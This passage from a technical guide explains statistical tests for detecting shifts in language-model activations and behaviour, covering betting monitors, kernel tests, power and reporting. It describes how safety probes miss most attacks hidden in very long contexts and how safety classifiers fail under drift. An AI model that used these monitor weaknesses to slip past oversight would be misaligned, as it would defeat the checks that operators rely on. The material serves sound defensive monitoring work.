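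Continuous monitors usually have a different target, the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. A daily test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 days. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates the average run length by running each detector over a long stream of clean text and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. It then sets the detectors to the same run length before comparing how quickly they detect a real change. Otherwise, the detector with the most false alarms could appear fastest.

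### Betting tests

A betting test lets the operator look at the result after every prompt without raising the false-alarm rate. It keeps track of an imaginary gambler's wealth, which starts at 1:

1. Before the next prompt arrives, use past data to choose a score f that should rise if the traffic has changed, and a stake λ.
2. When the prompt arrives, compute r, its score minus the average score under the reference distribution.
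3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λr, with λ small enough to keep this factor positive.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

If nothing has changed, r averages zero, so the wealth does not grow on average, no matter how the rule chooses f. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

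Suppose half of all prompts normally contain code. Let f be 1 for these prompts and 0 for the others, with a stake of λ = 0.5. Each prompt with code then multiplies the wealth by 1.25, and each prompt without code multiplies it by 0.75. If the share of prompts with code rises to 80%, the wealth grows by about 13% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 25 prompts. A conventional test planned for a single look would need only about 15 prompts for 80% power. The betting test takes longer because it allows looking at any time, and the extra delay depends on the stake. The best stake for this change, λ = 1.2, would cut the delay to about 16 prompts, but choosing it requires knowing the size of the change.

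A late change takes longer to detect. While nothing changes, the typical wealth shrinks by about 3% per prompt, so after 100 normal prompts it is about 0.04. Recovering this loss doubles the delay to about 51 prompts.

To avoid this, a monitor can start a new bet of 1 at every prompt and track the total M:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ).

After t prompts without a change, M averages t, because the monitor has staked t units and none of them grows on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches A, the average run length is therefore at least A prompts. At 1,500 prompts a day, setting A to 45,000 gives at most about one false alarm a month. In the example, a bet that starts at the change reaches this threshold after about 90 prompts.

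### Learning what to bet on

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the monitor learns its score as data arrive. At each step, it estimates when the stream might have changed, trains a classifier to separate the points before and after then, and uses the classifier's output to bet on the next point. The true average score under the reference distribution is unknown, so the monitor estimates it from 30 trusted calibration points. It never trains on those points, because the score would then overfit them.

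They tested this on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes:

| Stream | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% |
| Bird photographs, first test | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% |
| Bird photographs, second test | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI, with clinicians' edits | A real update to the drafting model |

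One version used embeddings, and another used yes/no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions ambiance. At the same nominal run length, the question-based version was fastest on the reviews, while the embedding version did better on the clinical notes, where the update changed the overall structure. Averaging the two gave the fastest or nearly the fastest detection on every stream. Both versions detected changes faster than fixed-direction monitors on the reviews and the notes. On the reviews, even a direction derived from a description of the true change was slow, because the description did not match the change well in embedding space.

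These changes were large, and none of the fixed monitors was a kernel test with a large reference sample. To detect a small shift across thousands of coordinates, a betting test would also have to learn the shift's direction from the monitored data, with the same large loss of power as a learned kernel.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration points, the average run length fell short of its target only with 10 points and the longest target, 10,000. But averaging over calibration sets can hide early alarms, because a set that happens to produce an extremely long run raises the average.

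One of the simulations used a fixed score with a standard deviation of 0.22. The average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04, and about one calibration set in six gives an average that is too low by at least that much. With λ = 0.5, an error of 0.04 makes the wealth grow by about 1.4% per prompt when nothing has changed, so it reaches 45,000 in fewer than 800 prompts. At a threshold of 300, Zhou and colleagues found that alarm times with 30 calibration points were similar to those with the exact average. A monitor designed to run for a month between false alarms should use a few thousand calibration points.

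Betting corrects only for repeated looks at the data. The theory assumes that points are independent and come from one distribution until the shift, so a monitor that learns to bet on the nightly change in traffic will raise an alarm every night. Operators still have to combine related prompts into one unit and allow for ordinary variation.

### How many reshuffles to use

A permutation test at the 5% level needs at least 19 reshuffles to be able to raise an alarm. Using few reshuffles makes the threshold noisy, which reduces power but does not increase the false-alarm rate. A test that would have 80% power with unlimited reshuffles has about 72% with 19 and 79% with 199.

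Stricter significance levels need more reshuffles. A daily test at level 1/600 needs at least 599, and about 6,000 to keep the loss of power small. Running 6,000 reshuffles on two samples of 4,600 means adding up about 250 billion stored similarities. A GPU can do this quickly for one test, but the amount of computation grows if the monitor covers many layers and kernels.

### A kernel test that needs no reshuffling

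Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, change the MMD estimate so that its distribution is known when nothing has changed. As in the deep-kernel test, they pair each reference point with a monitored point and compute Hᵢⱼ, whose average over all i ≠ j is the ordinary MMD estimate. The new statistic compares each point pair i only with earlier ones:

T = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/i) · Σⱼ﹤ᵢ Hᵢⱼ.

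If nothing has changed, each new term averages zero whatever the earlier data were, so the running total T is a martingale. Dividing T by its estimated standard deviation gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal in large samples, and the test raises an alarm when this statistic exceeds 1.645. The test takes about as much computation as calculating MMD once.

In simulations with 200 points per sample and 10 to 500 coordinates, the statistic closely followed the normal distribution for both Gaussian and heavier-tailed data. The simulations used 2,000 repetitions, too few to check the threshold for a level as strict as 1/600. The theorem does not cover a bandwidth computed from the tested samples, as in the median heuristic, although the simulations used one without apparent harm. A monitor can avoid this gap by computing the bandwidth from archived reference prompts.

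Chatterjee and Ramdas report that the martingale test has only slightly less power than MMD with 200 permutations. For weak shifts in high dimension, the loss of power should be larger and grow slowly with the sample size, because dividing by i gives too much weight to the earliest pairs. The signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 1.5 with 200 points per sample and 1.9 with 4,600. In the running example, the test would therefore need about 9,000 prompts per sample instead of 4,600. Reshuffling is better when prompts are scarce, and the martingale test makes more sense when prompts are plentiful and the monitor has to run thousands of tests.

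## Reading an alarm, and reading silence

A test with enough data will detect almost any real change, including changes that nobody would act on. Suppose the mean activation moves by 0.05 standard deviations in total, across 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates. A typical prompt lies 64 standard deviations from the mean, so the shift is less than a thousandth of that distance. At α = 0.05, the power formulas give:

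| Prompts per sample | Power, direction unknown | Power, direction known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,600 | 6% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 17% | nearly 100% |
| 200,000 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 500,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

An alarm at 200,000 prompts would be correct, because the distributions do differ, but it would not mean that anything is wrong. Better tests raise this alarm with fewer prompts, as the last column shows.

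### Significance, size and effect

The p-value depends on the size of the shift and the number of prompts, so it can't measure the size of the shift alone. The operator should estimate Ψ separately, by subtracting the expected noise from the squared distance between the sample means. With 200,000 prompts per sample and an estimated Ψ of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 0.066.

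A small Ψ can still matter. The mean also moves by 0.05 if one prompt in 400 comes from a new group 20 standard deviations away, such as users of a new email template or people attempting an attack.

The effect of a shift depends on the system that uses the activations. A linear probe, for example, is a small classifier that scores an activation by its position along one direction. A shift of one standard deviation in a random direction typically moves the probe's average score by only 0.016 standard deviations, because the random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations along the probe's own direction moves the average score by 0.3, about twenty times as much.

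*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) added artificial drift to the embeddings that safety classifiers use, and found that the classifiers failed sharply at a drift of about 1% to 2%. Their average confidence could stay at 70–75% while their balanced accuracy was 50–55%, close to guessing, so finding such failures takes labelled examples.

### A shift that disables some probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Except for one probe, it did not include long contexts, which in the tests ran to as many as a million tokens. The table gives the share of attacks that each probe missed:

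| Probe | Short prompts | Long contexts | Multi-turn conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention, also trained on long contexts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |

The linear probe fails on long contexts because averaging dilutes the attack. A 1,000-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.1% of the average. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but the other tokens still dilute the signal. The probe in the last row scores short windows and keeps the highest score, so the surrounding text matters much less. Training on long contexts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

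A shift test would probably detect a move to such long prompts easily, but its p-value would be the same whichever probe the operator had deployed. The shift makes the system miss almost all attacks if it uses the linear probe, but does no harm if it uses the windowed probe. The linear probe also flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so the operator could not detect the problem from its alarm count.

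All four probes performed worse on multi-turn conversations, even though the training data included some. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe will work well on a kind of input just because it was trained on examples.

### Finding what changed

For MMD, the witness function locates the difference between the samples. Its value at an input x is the average similarity of x to the monitored sample minus its average similarity to the reference sample:

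w(x) = (1/n) · Σⱼ k(x, yⱼ) − (1/n) · Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The witness is positive where monitored inputs are more common than reference inputs and negative where they are less common. The squared MMD is the witness's average over the monitored distribution minus its average over the reference distribution, so an input's witness value measures its contribution to the distance.

In the earlier example with three points per sample, the reference sample was 0, 1, 2, the monitored sample was 3, 4, 5, and the bandwidth was 2. Three new points would have these values:

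| New point | Similarity to monitored sample | Similarity to reference sample | Witness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.168 | 0.662 |
| 20 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The point at 20 is the most unusual, but it does not help explain the difference between the samples because it resembles neither. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) makes the same distinction for particle physics. An ordinary-looking event can belong to an anomalous group if too many events like it occur, while an isolated extreme event may be unrelated to the discrepancy.

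The witness can be misleading in high dimension. At the median bandwidth the kernel is nearly linear, so the witness ranks prompts along the difference between the two sample means, which is mostly noise. With 4,600 prompts per sample and Ψ² = 0.1, the average witness values of the two samples lie 1.37 standard deviations apart, but on fresh prompts the gap is only 0.07. The averages for the original samples would be 1.33 apart even with no shift, because each prompt contributes to the mean of its own sample. Leaving out each prompt's similarity with itself removes this bias, but prompts that resemble each other by chance can still score highly.

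Any explanation therefore needs a check on data that played no part in finding it:

1. Set aside half of each sample before reading any prompts.
2. Compute the witness on the other half.
3. Read the monitored prompts with the highest values and the reference prompts with the lowest.
4. Turn each apparent pattern into a yes/no question, such as "does this prompt ask for medical advice?"
5. Answer the questions for the prompts set aside, without knowing which sample each came from, and test whether the shares differ.

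Suppose medical prompts have risen from 5% to 8% of traffic, and each held-out half contains 2,300 prompts. The last step has about a 90% chance of confirming the rise, even with a Bonferroni correction for twenty questions. The operator can then remove the medical prompts from both halves and repeat the shift test. Another alarm would mean that the rise in medical prompts doesn't fully explain the shift.

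*AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) shows that the scores from a classifier two-sample test can replace the kernel witness. When the two samples are the same size, the ideal score is the probability that an input came from a given sample, so scores near 0 or 1 mark inputs that are much more common in one sample than in the other. In an example with handwritten digits, zeros are removed from one sample, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images make the difference visible.

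Some differences are hard to explain with individual examples. *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (2016) points out that the MMD witness is hard to interpret when the distributions differ at particular frequencies, for example when one density has a fine ripple. It proposes comparing the samples at locations chosen for test power, which accounts for the noise at each location.

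### Tests with a tolerance

An operator who expects small, harmless changes can build a tolerance into the test. The null hypothesis is then that the distance between the distributions is at most ε, instead of exactly zero.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply this idea to a model's answers. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts the original score b and the current score b′ into a bet. Each prompt multiplies the auditor's imaginary wealth by

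(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

and the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, as in other betting tests.

The distance is the largest difference in any allowed network's average output between the two sets of scores. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. The wealth therefore doesn't grow on average, and the false-alarm guarantee holds.

Richter and colleagues set ε = 0 and tested three models against versions they had fine-tuned to remove safety training, using up to 2,000 prompts per test. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect more heavily altered ones. False-alarm rates for the three original models stayed below 5%.

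They set the tolerance by measuring changes that an auditor would accept. For toxicity, they compared Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings, which gave ε = 0.0038. In every run of 4,000 prompts at this tolerance, the test flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

For translation, comparing simple prompts with prompts that included examples gave ε = 0.0072. The test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 samples. Aya translated much better, so this alarm marked an improvement. With larger models, adding examples to the prompts changed the scores so much that ε rose to 0.0604, and the test detected no difference between Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B in 600 samples.

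With a tolerance of ε, the test can also miss changes larger than ε. The wealth grows in the long run only if the average logarithm of the numerator exceeds ε, and that average can be far below the distance. Suppose toxic answers rise from 5% to 10%, and the two models' answers are independent. The distance can be close to 0.05, but even the best bet increases the wealth by only about 0.9% per prompt before the division by e^ε. At ε = 0.02, that division removes about 2%, so the wealth shrinks and the test will probably never detect the doubling. Richter and colleagues estimate distances from the betting factors themselves, which probably keeps their tolerances small enough for the wealth to grow. An auditor who sets ε differently should check the test's power with planted changes.

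The audit also requires a scoring function for the behaviour being tested, which is hard to build for deception. It is not designed to detect a backdoor that only a rare trigger activates.

### Tests that ignore harmless shifts

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests for a rise in the model's error rate instead of a change in its inputs. The test raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the error rate for new data exceeds an upper bound for reference data by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The bounds remain valid under continuous monitoring.

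One experiment corrupted images of handwritten digits by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them, or moving the digits. All the corruptions were visible, but only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten percentage points. To a person, moving a digit is arguably the least harmful of these changes. An ordinary shift test would probably flag all three corruptions.

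This method needs correct labels for new data, although they can arrive late. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that predicts where the first will make large errors. They use labelled data to choose a cutoff for the predicted error, then monitor the share of new inputs above it. The second model's predictions can be quite inaccurate, as long as they separate most high-error inputs from low-error ones.

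Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, this method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, the cutoff method detected 48% of harmful shifts, but only 1.9% of its alarms were false.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs wrongly predicted to have high error do not become more common. A new group of harmless prompts could break this assumption if they resemble prompts the model used to get wrong. The second model may also miss errors on prompts unlike any in its training data, which reduces the test's power to detect the shifts an operator may fear most.

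Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the inputs that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. This check takes less work and fits well with a witness function. A hundred labels may be enough to reveal a serious failure. The measured accuracy applies to the new inputs, not to all traffic. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on a group that makes up 1% of prompts, overall accuracy falls by only 0.45 percentage points.

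### What silence rules out

A test that raises no alarm gives evidence only against shifts that it would probably have detected. The operator should therefore report the smallest shift that the test detects with 80% power. In the running example with 4,096 coordinates, nΨ² has to be about 458, so the smallest such shift is

Ψ ≈ √(458/n).

With 1,500 prompts per sample, the test has 80% power to detect a shift of 0.55 standard deviations, so it would miss one in five shifts of that size. For 95% power, the shift has to be about 0.64 standard deviations.

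These figures cover only mean shifts, and the same test can miss large changes in variance. The operator should therefore add several kinds of change to real reference data and increase each until the test detects it in 80% of runs. The report should include all the results, including any kind of change the test never detects reliably.

The size of the planted shift should not come from the monitored sample. When a test raises no alarm, calculating its power at the estimated shift adds no information, because a small estimate produces both a high p-value and a low calculated power.

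An equivalence test addresses silence more directly by reversing the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least a margin θ, so rejecting it is evidence that they differ by less than θ. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops two such tests for MMD. One uses a normal approximation, which can too often declare different distributions equivalent when θ is small. The other uses resampling and controls this error better, but has less power.

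The resampling test loses much of its power in high dimension because it allows separately for the sampling error of each sample. With 4,600 prompts per sample and the median bandwidth, we calculate that even identical distributions would pass only if θ corresponded to a mean shift of about 3.7 standard deviations. The ordinary test detects a shift of 0.32 standard deviations with 80% power. For mean shifts, a confidence limit on Ψ is much more informative. If the estimate of Ψ² is zero, the one-sided 95% upper limit on Ψ is about 0.26.

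### What a report of the test should state

A reader needs the following to judge either an alarm or silence:

- **Representation:** the model version, layer and pooling rule, and any rescaling or reduction.
- **Samples:** the dates, how the operator selected the prompts, and the number of independent units in each sample, such as customers or conversations.
- **Kernel:** the bandwidths or training procedure, and whether any of these choices used the monitored sample.
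- **Threshold:** the significance level, the number of reshuffles, what the test reshuffled, and how many tests or days the level covers.
- **False alarms:** how often the whole procedure raised an alarm on trusted periods.
- **Result:** the p-value and the estimated size of the shift, with a confidence interval.
- **Power:** the smallest planted shift of each kind that the test detected in 80% of runs, and the kinds it could not detect.
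- **Explanation:** what seems to have changed, how many explanations the operator tried, and the result on fresh data.
- **Effect:** the change in the error rate of any system that uses the activations, with the labels or proxy behind it, or a statement that nobody has measured it.
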